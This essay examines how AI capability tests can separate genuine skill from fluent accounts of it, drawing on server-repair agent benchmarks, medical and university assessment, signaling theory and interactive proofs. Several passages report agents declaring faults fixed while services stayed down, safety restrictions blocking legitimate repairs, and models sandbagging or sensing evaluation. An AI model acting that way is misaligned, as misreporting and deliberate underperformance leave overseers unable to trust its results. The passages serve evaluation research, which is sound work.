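# Capability evaluations that fluent text cannot pass: telling an AI model's competence from plausible descriptions of it

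## The problem: a good account of a skill is not the skill

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Buyers use these tests to choose products, and developers and officials use them to decide how much safeguarding a model needs. Most of the models tested are language models, which learn to produce text and can often operate other software too. Their fluency makes them hard to test, because they can write a convincing account of how to do something they cannot do, and an examiner who grades the account may credit them with an ability they lack.

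Suppose a company's web service has stopped answering because someone entered the wrong network port in its settings. An engineer could describe the symptoms to a model, ask for a written diagnosis and repair plan, and have a colleague mark the answer. She could also give the model access to the machines and check an hour later whether customers' requests get through. The model could produce a good plan by reasoning about the evidence or by recalling similar incidents, but the plan does not show whether the model would enter the right commands, notice that one of them had failed, and stop before it broke something else. If the service works again after the model has acted on it, the company has what it wants. This does not prove that the model understood the fault, since restarting a program can clear a fault for a while without removing its cause.

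Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, ran both tests on the same agents, an agent being a model together with the software that lets it act. Their benchmark, or standard set of test problems, consists of 90 failures in live server systems. For each failure the agent first submits a diagnosis in ordinary prose, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) marks it against nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then attempts the repair, and a program inspects the running system. One of the agents was Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, running on a model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its published success rates work out to these counts for the 270 runs without added distractions:

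| | Service repaired | Service not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 164 | 32 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 40 | 34 |

In 72 runs, more than a quarter, the diagnosis was correct but the repair failed, or the reverse. Careless marking cannot explain that many mismatches, because the judge matched a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Someone who saw only the totals could take either score as a stand-in for the other, because they are almost the same, with 196 correct diagnoses and 204 successful repairs.

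Across all the agents, repair succeeded 68–89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22–62% of the time after a wrong one. A correct diagnosis probably helps, although some of the difference may arise because easy failures are easy both to diagnose and to repair. Clark and colleagues observed that, in the repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis, some agents matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. Others saw that the failure persisted and revised their view, so they eventually understood the failure better than their written answer suggested.

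The gap between diagnosing a problem and fixing it can be much larger. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used 302 recorded incidents from a sample online shop. The strongest language-model methods named the faulty service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but chose a valid recovery action in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when a method had identified both the service and the type of fault, its chosen action was invalid 39.5–62.0% of the time. A typical mistake was to restart a service when the fault was in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. Actions were scored against a prepared list of valid plans, so a working remedy that wasn't on the list could have counted as a failure. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where faults arrive continuously and overlap, agents often located the fault but rarely repaired it in time when the load rose, and the best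 of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100.

Newer models can fail even after taking the right steps. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents, including some built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 1,638 attempts the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, yet 672 of those attempts failed. In about half of the failures, the agent had declared the job finished while the service was still unhealthy. The problem also appears in tasks far simpler than server repair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states the correct algorithm for a problem, even as working code, but fails to carry out the steps itself.

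### What a score means

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from 2026, distinguishes the transcript of a test, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, the state of things at the end. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Whether a tester should score the account of a skill or the skill itself depends on the claim the score has to support. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the tester says it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Researchers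 still often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) criticises.

The term comes from psychological testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Marks for the repair plan could be sound evidence that a model can draft an incident report but poor evidence that it can look after the servers overnight. Messick also described "construct-irrelevant easiness", which occurs when something extraneous lets a person answer well without the ability being tested, making the score invalidly high. His examples include a sight-reading test in which the musician has already practised the piece. Good prose can raise a model's marks in the same way, though whether prose is extraneous is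 open to argument. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but still belong in a test of broader mathematical competence. Similarly, a company that wants a model to brief its customers during outages has good reason to reward fluency.

A tester can measure how many marks fluency earns by itself by scoring a respondent that writes well but is known to lack the ability. This score is the uninformed baseline. If a fluent respondent with no understanding of servers scored, say, 60 out of 100 on the repair plan, a model's score of 65 would be weak evidence of skill. Fu and colleagues ran a crude version of this check with an agent that did nothing. It scored zero on all 20 of their tasks, while a scripted correct repair got full marks on each.

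Doing nothing is a low bar, and Fu and colleagues also tested a case closer to the fluent respondent. They modified a task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second and no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. The diagnosis check accepted these reports, but the outcome checks failed all 11. Fu and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents were overconfident, each having made a test entry that happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

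### Miller's pyramid

Medical schools have long faced the same difficulty, since a student can write well about patients and treat them badly. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, proposed a pyramid of four levels on which an examiner can place any test of clinical ability. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, glosses the levels as knowledge, competence, performance and action. They transfer to the failing server without much strain:

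| Level | In medicine | With the failing server |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Knowledge | The model answers questions about network ports |
| Knows how | Competence | It writes a correct diagnosis and repair plan |
| Shows how | Performance | It restores a test system under examination |
| Does | Action | It keeps a company's real services running in ordinary use |

The level of a test depends on the claim someone draws from it. In SREGym, the agent has to query a live system before it can write its diagnosis, so the written answer is a performance of diagnosis, at the level of "shows how". The same answer reaches only "knows how" as evidence that the agent can repair the system.

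Even the most realistic benchmark does not reach the top level, "does". Norcini points out that observation at this level has to be routine or covert, because otherwise it becomes another artificial test. Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, so Fu and colleagues kept signs of evaluation out of their instructions. According to *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021), Miller himself emphasised simulation, which suits "shows how", and left the assessment of "does" in the workplace largely unexplored.

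A higher level of Miller's pyramid is not always better evidence. Norcini called it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that assessment in practice reflects routine performance much better than assessment under test conditions. A doctor's results in practice also depend on how ill the patients were, and a fair estimate needs many patients. *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) recounts Miller's view that no single method could capture medical practice and that each level needed its own method.

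### Authorship and ability

Universities have spent years on a related problem, contract cheating, in which a student gets someone else to do assessed work. In *The prevention of contract cheating in an online environment*, a guide for Australia's higher-education regulator, Dawson stresses that it can happen with any type of task, and without payment or a formal contract. In a large Australian university survey, about 6% of students admitted to it. Software that searches for copied passages doesn't help, because the ghostwriter produces a new piece for each student. Markers also tend to miss it unless someone has told them to look for it.

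The comparison with AI is useful because in both settings the examiner has to infer an ability from a polished product. That inference assumes that the candidate produced the work and that producing it takes the ability in question. Contract cheating makes only the first assumption false. When a student buys an essay on thermodynamics, the essay may still be excellent evidence that the person who wrote it understands thermodynamics.

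An AI evaluator rarely has reason to doubt that the model wrote an answer, because the test software recorded it. The evaluator still has to determine whether producing the answer shows the claimed ability. When an engineer writes a sound repair plan unaided, the reader can reasonably assume that the engineer has some experience of repairs. That assumption is much weaker for a model trained on enormous quantities of text, including much about repairs.

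This difference affects which of the universities' methods are worth borrowing. Dawson notes that the author field of a Word file sometimes exposes a cheating student, and that software can compare a submission with the student's earlier work. Both techniques establish who wrote something, so they are of little use to an evaluator who already knows. Questioning a candidate about the work is more useful, at least in principle, because it gives evidence of ability as well as authorship.

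A model that can write a correct algorithm but not carry it out can pass the code to an external interpreter, which runs it correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends this as a practical way around the knowing-doing gap. The ability then belongs to the model and the interpreter together. Anthropic accordingly treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and its surrounding software together. That is reasonable as long as the claim is about the combination, but if a buyer connects the same model to different tools, the new combination is untested.

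Memorised answers are closer to ghostwriting, since the model produces the text but someone else did the thinking. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused at least some items from earlier benchmarks, which raises the chance that a model was trained on those items. Fu and colleagues used three test applications, two of which are public. They planted new faults in the applications and blocked the agents from websites that host source code.

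Human help makes it harder to judge a model's competence from its results. The same problem arises in medicine, where Norcini argues that patients' results are a fair measure of a doctor only if they are due to that doctor alone, which is unrealistic when a team delivers the care. Similarly, if an engineer rewrites the instructions after every failed attempt, or approves only the sensible commands, the results are partly due to the engineer.

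### Four designs and two kinds of error

Examiners have four main ways to find out whether a candidate has the ability that a written answer suggests. An expert can read the answer closely for errors and vagueness that a competent person would have avoided. An examiner can ask follow-up questions, as in a viva (an oral examination, often about submitted work), so that the candidate has to defend or adapt the plan on the spot. Examiners can also replace the textbook question with an authentic task, which resembles real work, such as an outage with misleading alarms and incomplete logs. Finally, they can use an outcome check, which scores whether the service was restored, regardless of how the answer was worded.

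All four can err in both directions. In the counts for Claude Code, an examiner who marked only the diagnosis would have passed 32 runs in which the service stayed down and failed 40 in which it recovered. Overrating a model misleads a buyer who puts it in charge of the servers at night. It also leads to safeguards against an ability the model does not have, and safeguards have drawbacks. Fu and colleagues found that security restrictions built into commercial models occasionally blocked legitimate repair work. Retrying usually solved the problem, but a model that still refused after three retries received a fail, so the restrictions could also lower its score.

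Underrating a model is the more worrying error when the ability is dangerous, because a developer who believes a model cannot break into a server has no reason to guard against it. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but low scores often have more ordinary causes. Messick's term "construct-irrelevant difficulty" covers cases such as a knowledge test that requires so much reading that people who know the subject score poorly. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than a lack of ability. In one benchmark, a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the grading program checked only one location.

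## Theory: what makes an answer hard to fake

How much an answer reveals about a respondent's ability depends on how often someone without the ability would have given the same answer. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

P(answer | able) ÷ P(answer | fluent but unable)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that an able respondent gives the answer, divided by the chance that a fluent respondent without the ability gives it. A tester starts with some odds that the respondent is able and multiplies them by this ratio after seeing the answer.

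Suppose that 95% of respondents who can restore a failed web service could write a convincing essay on how to do it, and that 80% of fluent respondents who cannot restore one could too. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A tester who began with even odds and then read a convincing essay should raise her estimate that the respondent can restore a service only from 50% to 54%. The 80% is an uninformed baseline expressed as a pass rate, and a better essay question would have to lower it.

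Now suppose the tester hides a random six-digit number in a customer record that the service returns only when it is working, and asks for the number. An able agent might get it 90% of the time, while an unable one has to guess, with one chance in a million. The ratio is 900,000. Even a tester who had given the agent one chance in a thousand of being able should be 99.9% sure that it is able after seeing the right number. The answer contains no prose, and it is strong evidence only because the number is so hard to get any other way. If an unable agent could read the record straight off the disk, the denominator would be the chance that it thinks of looking there.

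Real tests usually fall between these two cases. In Clark and colleagues' counts for Claude Code, a correct diagnosis was about 1.7 times as common in runs that ended in a repair (80%) as in runs that did not (48%). As evidence that the repair will succeed, a correct diagnosis is therefore much closer to the essay than to the secret number.

### When faking costs too much

An unable respondent may fail to produce a good answer only because doing so would take too much effort or money. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) presents an economic model of this idea. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can observe their education. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting effort as well as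 money. Education is assumed not to make anyone more productive.

The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it is worth an extra 1. The threshold separates the groups if its cost is below that benefit for the able (*y*\*/2 < 1) and above it for the unable (*y*\* > 1). Any threshold between 1 and 2 will do. At 1.5, the sums are as follows:

| Group | Cost of qualifying | Pay minus cost if qualified | Pay if not qualified |
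|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| More productive | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

Only the more productive workers gain by qualifying, so the employer can trust the qualification.

If the qualification is a long written proposal and a writing tool cuts both groups' costs to a hundredth, qualifying costs 0.015 or 0.0075, and everyone does it. The employer learns nothing from the proposals and, if the groups are equally large, pays everyone the average of 1.5. The requirement can persist anyway, because an applicant who skips the proposal is still paid only 1. Spence showed that job prerequisites can be stable in this way while conveying no information, which could clearly happen to cover letters.

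In principle the employer could respond by asking for more writing. If the costs are *a*₁*y* for the less productive group and *a*₂*y* for the more productive one, the threshold has to lie between 1/*a*₁ and 1/*a*₂. With costs at a hundredth of their old level, that means between 100 and 200, so the employer would have to require about a hundred times as much writing, which is too much for anyone to read. Spence noted that separating the groups also requires enough possible levels of the signal in the right range of cost. If education came only in amounts of 1 or 3, no threshold in the example would work. If the tool makes writing equally easy for both groups, there is no range left for a threshold, and the employer cannot tell them apart by the length of their proposals.

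Spence pointed out that a signal may also be hard to fake for one ability but not for another. A demanding essay could still distinguish good writers from bad ones after it no longer distinguished engineers from everyone else.

Language models earn no wages, so the theory applies better to their developers, who gain from high scores. A developer who fakes an ability spends mostly on building a system that passes without it, and each further answer then costs almost nothing.

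### Questions the candidate cannot foresee

Cryptographers have found a stronger protection that does not depend on how much effort faking takes. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines an interactive proof, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has limited time but can toss coins in secret. If the statement is true, the verifier must accept it with probability close to 1. If it is false, the prover must have no more than a tiny chance of success, whatever strategy it uses.

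One example uses remainders. When the divisor is 7, square numbers (other than multiples of 7) leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4, so 3 is a "non-square". To test a prover who claims this, the verifier secretly picks a number, squares it, and tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply the result by 3. If the number is 2, the verifier sends either 4 or 5 (the remainder of 12). The prover must say whether the verifier multiplied by 3, and can always tell, because 4 is a square and 5 is not. If the claim had been about 2, which is a square, the verifier would have sent 4 or 1. Both are squares, and each could have arisen either way, so the prover could only guess. Anyone can check by hand which remainders are squares when the divisor is 7, but no quick method is known for very large divisors whose factors are secret.

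A false claim survives one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*. Its chance of surviving is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty. The verifier does not need to know how the prover works. Goldwasser and colleagues observed that the verifier need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses, which is useful for testing a system whose workings are obscure.

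An interactive proof shows that a statement is true, but a tester usually wants to know what information the candidate has. Cryptographers use proofs of knowledge for this. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines them using an "extractor", an efficient program that questions the prover. Roughly, the prover knows a solution if the extractor could get it from the prover.

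Their example involves two networks of dots and lines that are identical except for the labels on the dots. The prover claims to know how the labels correspond. She shuffles the labels again to make a third network and sends it to the verifier, who tosses a coin to decide whether to ask her to match it to the first network or the second. Without the solution, she can prepare for only one of these requests, so she passes half the time. The extractor can return her to the moment after she sent the third network and make the other request. Together, the two answers show how the first network matches the second, so a prover able to give both already had enough information to work out the solution.

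In the formal definition, *p* is the chance that the prover convinces the verifier, and κ (kappa) is the "knowledge error", the chance of passing without the knowledge. Whenever *p* exceeds κ, the extractor must produce the solution within an expected number of steps of at most

|*x*|^*c* ÷ (*p* − κ)

where |*x*| is the length of the problem and *c* is a constant. In the network example κ is 1/2. A prover who passes 51% of the time therefore still counts as knowing the solution, although the limit on the extractor's work is 50 times higher than for a prover who always passes.

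An examiner can restart a language model from a saved conversation and ask it a different question, which is impossible with a human student. The theory's idea of a solution is harder to apply to language models. A computer can quickly check whether a matching of labels is correct, but competence at running servers has no compact form that can be checked this way.

The 1/2^*k* bound is also easy to misapply. Bellare and Goldreich proved that repeating a test *m* times in sequence reduces the knowledge error from κ to about κ^*m*. Their proof requires the verifier to act independently in each round, but it allows the prover to link her answers across rounds. The guarantee still holds because she cannot predict the verifier's next coin toss.

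Ordinary exam questions come with no such guarantee. Suppose a tester asks ten yes-or-no questions on each of many topics, and the model lacks the relevant ability. On a tenth of the topics it has a shortcut that gets all ten right, on another tenth it has a misconception that gets all ten wrong, and on the rest it guesses. It answers about half of all the questions correctly, as it would by guessing throughout, but it gets full marks on about 10% of topics, roughly a hundred times the 1 in 1,024 that independent guesses would give. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the shortcut works on those too.

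### The Turing test and the Winograd schemas

In the Turing test, an interrogator holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. The interrogator can ask follow-up questions, but Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that the test rewards evasion. A machine has to pretend to be someone even to answer a question about its height, and conversation is flexible enough to let it avoid difficult questions. In transcripts of the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test, they found puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, but few direct answers. Judges had five minutes, too little to get past small talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides generally conceded that entrants had designed their programs only to win the prize for best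 competitor.

Levesque and colleagues proposed a multiple-choice test in which evasive answers would not help. Each question is based on a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, which is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In the best-known example, a trophy won't go into a suitcase because "it's too big", and the candidate has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The tester picks one of the two versions at random. Any trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, gives the same answer to both versions, so it is right half the time on average. Levesque and colleagues also tried to choose words whose associations would not give the answer away, and called the resulting questions "Google-proof", provided that nobody had posted the answers online.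 People find the questions easy, but the researchers hoped that a machine would need common sense to do better than guessing.

The schemas remained difficult for AI systems for several years. At a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would lead "very smart engineering types" to look for clever tricks without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher predicted that a bright graduate student would beat the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

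Simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 schema sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the question is what the speaker must get repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to suggest the answer. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for subtler clues by deleting the two candidate nouns, which leaves fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody could sensibly answer these, yet a trained model called RoBERTa got 60.7% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

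Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. Under this stricter scoring, RoBERTa's score on the original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, and every model they tried performed at chance without special training on such puzzles. They concluded that the apparent progress had come mostly from training on tens of thousands of similar examples.

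The paired scores also show that answers to twin sentences are correlated. On WinoGrande, a much larger collection written to replace the original schemas, RoBERTa answered 71.5% of sentences correctly and got both twins right in 58.5% of pairs. If its answers had been independent at that accuracy, it would have gotten both right in about 51% of pairs. Differences in difficulty between pairs would be enough to explain the gap, and they are a common reason for a model's errors to cluster.

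The condition that nobody had posted the answers online also failed. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large collection of training text contains 58.2% of the original schemas. However, the paper found that memorisation had little effect on WinoGrande scores. All ten of the older open models it tested did worse when WinoGrande's sentences were paraphrased, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78% to 70%. Some of the fall may come from the scoring method rather than weak reasoning, because paraphrasing also changed which words the method measured.

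Kocijan and colleagues judged that solving the schemas was no substitute for common-sense reasoning. Newer models may well have the common sense that the schemas were meant to detect, but a high score can no longer show it. The sentences stayed the same while systems without common sense became more likely to pass, which lowered the likelihood ratio. A claim that a test is hard to fake is therefore a claim about the systems available at the time, at least where the difficulty depends on what those systems cannot do. Tests borrowed from human education also assume that models misunderstand things in the ways people do. A test that uses a fresh random secret stays hard to fake for longer, because more capable models are no better at guessing six random digits, although they may be better at finding another way to the file.

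One early suggestion for strengthening Winograd schemas was to make systems explain their answers. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that free-form explanations are harder to evaluate, and easy marking was one of the schemas' main attractions. Requiring explanations would also have brought fluent prose back into the test.

### Why a failure reveals less than a success

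Goldwasser and colleagues made their definition deliberately one-sided. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, but nobody has to prove that a false one is false. Tests of ability have a similar asymmetry, which the secret number makes easy to see. An unable agent almost never finds the number, but an able agent may also fail, because of a badly worded prompt, a missing tool or a deliberate decision to underperform. The table shows what happens as an able agent's success rate falls, for a tester who starts with even odds:

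| Able agent's success rate | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900,000 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 50%, with a poor prompt | 500,000 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 5%, when sandbagging | 50,000 | 0.95 | 49% |

In every row, a success is overwhelming evidence of ability. A failure is good evidence of inability only if the tester has reason to think that an able agent would have tried and succeeded. Success is the stronger evidence here because the secret is well guarded, and in a badly guarded test failure can be stronger. In the essay example, a bad essay lowers the chance of ability from 50% to 20%, while a good one raises it only to 54%.

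Passing a test is therefore evidence of competence only to the extent that the test prevents faking. Levesque and colleagues mention a program that got past captchas, the distorted digits that websites use to keep out machines, without being able to read them. The program showed the captchas to visitors of another website, who had to solve them to get in.

How a tester runs a model can greatly change its score. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 83.7% on WinoGrande in its developers' evaluation but 66% in Gevers and colleagues' tests, where it also did worse than a smaller model from the same family. The two evaluations may have used different questions, but differences in method probably explain part of such a large gap. Someone who had seen only the lower score would have underrated the model, even without any deliberate underperformance.

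Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, and it can be hard for testers to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were holding back, and on which tasks. The second team read transcripts, tried prompts designed to draw out hidden ability, and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the first phase, it misjudged all but one of the models.

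A very low score can reveal that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Neuropsychologists use this idea to catch patients who feign impairment. Someone who knows nothing should get about half of 100 two-choice questions right, and would score 35 or below only about 0.2% of the time. A respondent who does that badly has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of the method on small language models told to underperform, which did not show this below-chance pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, followed the instruction by favouring a particular answer position. The method can therefore detect a model that avoids right answers, but not one that responds without trying to work out which answers are right.

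The kind of task may also matter. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which text in the prompt pushed models to underperform. On programming tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly but then produced correct code. The paper attributes this to the need for code that runs, and suggests that tests with structured outputs may be more reliable than multiple-choice or free-form ones. But code that runs can still contain a deliberate bug, so a more capable model might carry out the intention that these models only wrote down.

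## Experiments that hid ghost-written work among students' assignments

A tester can't judge how much a convincing answer shows about competence without knowing how often examiners accept fake ones. Researchers on contract cheating have measured this by buying assignments from ghostwriters and giving them to real markers, usually mixed with genuine student work. They then count how many of the bought assignments the markers catch.

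Two rates describe how well a marker detects bought assignments. Sensitivity is the share of bought assignments that she flags, and specificity is the share of genuine ones that she does not flag. Either rate alone can mislead, because a marker who flags everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

### Markers without a warning

Lisa Lines, a historian at the University of New South Wales, bought 26 history essays from 13 ghostwriting websites, half at undergraduate and half at master's level. Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016) reports that the academics who graded them believed they were reading students' work. The graders passed 18 of the 26 and gave two high distinctions. Turnitin, which searches for copied passages, found copying in only three. Lines noticed clues that an alert marker could have used, such as American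 English, odd synonyms apparently taken from a thesaurus, and the ghostwriter's name in the file's author field.

In *Contract cheating in UK higher education* (2018), Medway, Roper and Gillooly bought two essays on branding and had ten academics who taught the subject mark both. The average marks were 60.3 and 59.5 out of 100, on the border of an upper-second-class grade, though one marker gave the essays 40 and 70. The second essay cost £120 more because the researchers ordered it at first-class standard, but only three of the ten markers thought it was better.

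No marker in either study detected a purchased assignment. This is weak evidence that they couldn't have, because nobody had asked them to look. In their marking guide, Medway and colleagues asked for strengths, weaknesses and a mark, so a marker who suspected a purchase had no particular reason to write it down.

### Markers who knew what to look for

In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers at Deakin University in Australia the same 20 psychology assignments, six of them from contract cheating websites, and told them to flag the bought ones. The markers caught 62% of the bought assignments (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 96% of the genuine ones (specificity). The sensitivity estimate is based on only 42 judgments, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 46% to 76%, and all the assignments came from one course.

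Their larger follow-up was *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). Fifteen markers from psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology each judged 20 assignments from their own course, attended a three-hour workshop, and then judged another 20, making 600 decisions in all. Each batch again contained six bought assignments. Sensitivity rose from 58% before the workshop to 82% after it. Specificity went from 83% to 87%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

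For the workshop, the researchers picked the four assignments in each course on which markers had made the most mistakes, including at least one genuine and one bought. Markers from the same course debated each assignment for up to 20 minutes, then learned whether it was bought and revised their notes on the signs of a bought assignment. They spent the last hour drawing up a shared list of these signs, which the researchers emailed to them before the second round. The researchers declined to publish their own views on the signs, partly because ghostwriting companies would adapt.

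Every marker attended the workshop, so there was no control group. The improvement might have come from practice on the first 20 assignments, or from an easier second batch. Results also varied widely between courses. The two marketing markers went from catching a third of the bought work to making no mistakes.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment that helps show whether practice alone improves detection, although it used machine-written text and members of the public. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair a person had written. Participants who were told the answer after every pair got 65.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. The group without feedback did not improve during the session, which makes practice alone a less likely explanation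 for the Deakin result, though Deakin's second batch may have been easier. Participants without feedback were also wrong more often than right when they felt most certain.

Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) describes a later study in which Deakin researchers tested an early version of Turnitin's Authorship Investigate, which compares a submission with the student's previous work. Markers caught 48% of the bought assignments without the software's report and 59% with it, and they did not wrongly flag significantly more genuine work when they had the report. Turnitin funded the study and employed one of its authors.

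### How far to trust a flag

A university deciding whether to investigate a student needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged assignments that were bought. It depends on both the marker's skill and how common bought assignments are.

Suppose markers with the post-workshop error rates read 1,000 assignments, of which 30% are bought, as in the experiment. They flag 246 of the 300 bought assignments (82%) and 91 of the 700 genuine ones (13%), so 73% of their 337 flags are right. If only 5% are bought, the same markers flag 41 of the 50 bought assignments and about 124 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 25% of those flags are right, and the rest fall on honest students.

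The same sum for all three sets of published rates gives:

| Markers | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flags that are right, 30% bought | Flags that are right, 5% bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | about 15 | 87% | 45% |
| Follow-up, before workshop | 3.4 | 59% | 15% |
| Follow-up, after workshop | 6.3 | 73% | 25% |

The pilot markers missed twice as much bought work as the trained markers, but their flags would be more trustworthy because they rarely flagged genuine work. When bought work is rare, a few points of specificity improve the trustworthiness of a flag more than a large gain in sensitivity does.

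Nobody knows how much of the work submitted to universities is bought. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* cites a review in which 15.7% of students admitted to commercial contract cheating, well above the roughly 6% in the Australian survey mentioned earlier. Both figures are percentages of students, and a student who buys one essay probably writes most of the others, so the percentage of assignments that are bought is likely to be lower. The researchers concluded that a marker's suspicion is a reason to investigate but may not be enough to prove a case.

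### From ghostwriters to GPT-4

In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues entered 63 answers written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading. They submitted the answers under the names of 33 invented students, alongside 1,134 real submissions, and did not edit the text to disguise it (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024).

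Markers flagged four of the 63 machine-written answers, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. The answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than students' work on average, or roughly five marks out of 100. In the final-year course, however, they scored towards the bottom of the range, though that course had only three such answers.

The markers didn't know about the experiment, though they had standard guidance on spotting misconduct and virtually all of them knew that students might use AI. This put them somewhere between Lines's graders and the Deakin markers in how much warning they had. The study reports a sensitivity of 6% but no specificity, because Scarfe and colleagues could not tell which real students had also used AI.

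An explicit warning helped markers less with machine-written work than it had with bought essays. Kofinas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Academic Integrity of Authentic Assessments*, told eight markers at two British business schools that AI had modified some of the work they were about to grade. Each marker read 21 pieces: nine by students, nine that ChatGPT had partly rewritten and three that it had written entirely. They generally could not tell which pieces had involved AI, whether or not the assignment was realistic. The warning did change their marking. According to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025), some students' own work lost marks for being "too perfect".

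The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* describes a project that tested 55 assessments, in which each marker read ten genuine answers and six machine-written ones. Training helped the markers find more of the machine-written answers, but The Open University reported that it also led them to wrongly flag more genuine ones, so the first result alone would have made the training look successful.

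In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise machine-made content. For texts used to judge the author's competence, such as personal statements and academic manuscripts, average accuracy was 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one of the studies, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written texts and 64% of human ones. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, only about 8% of the texts those lecturers labelled machine-written would actually be so.

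Some readers do far better. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy course identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested readers on sets of 60 articles, half of them machine-written, with the human and machine-written articles matched by headline. Most readers did little better than chance, but five who often used language models for writing were highly accurate. Familiarity with how models write may matter more than marking experience, although both results come from very few people.

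### Software that looks for machine-written text

Software detectors have a mixed record. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as machine-written by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors rated them as more likely to be human-written.

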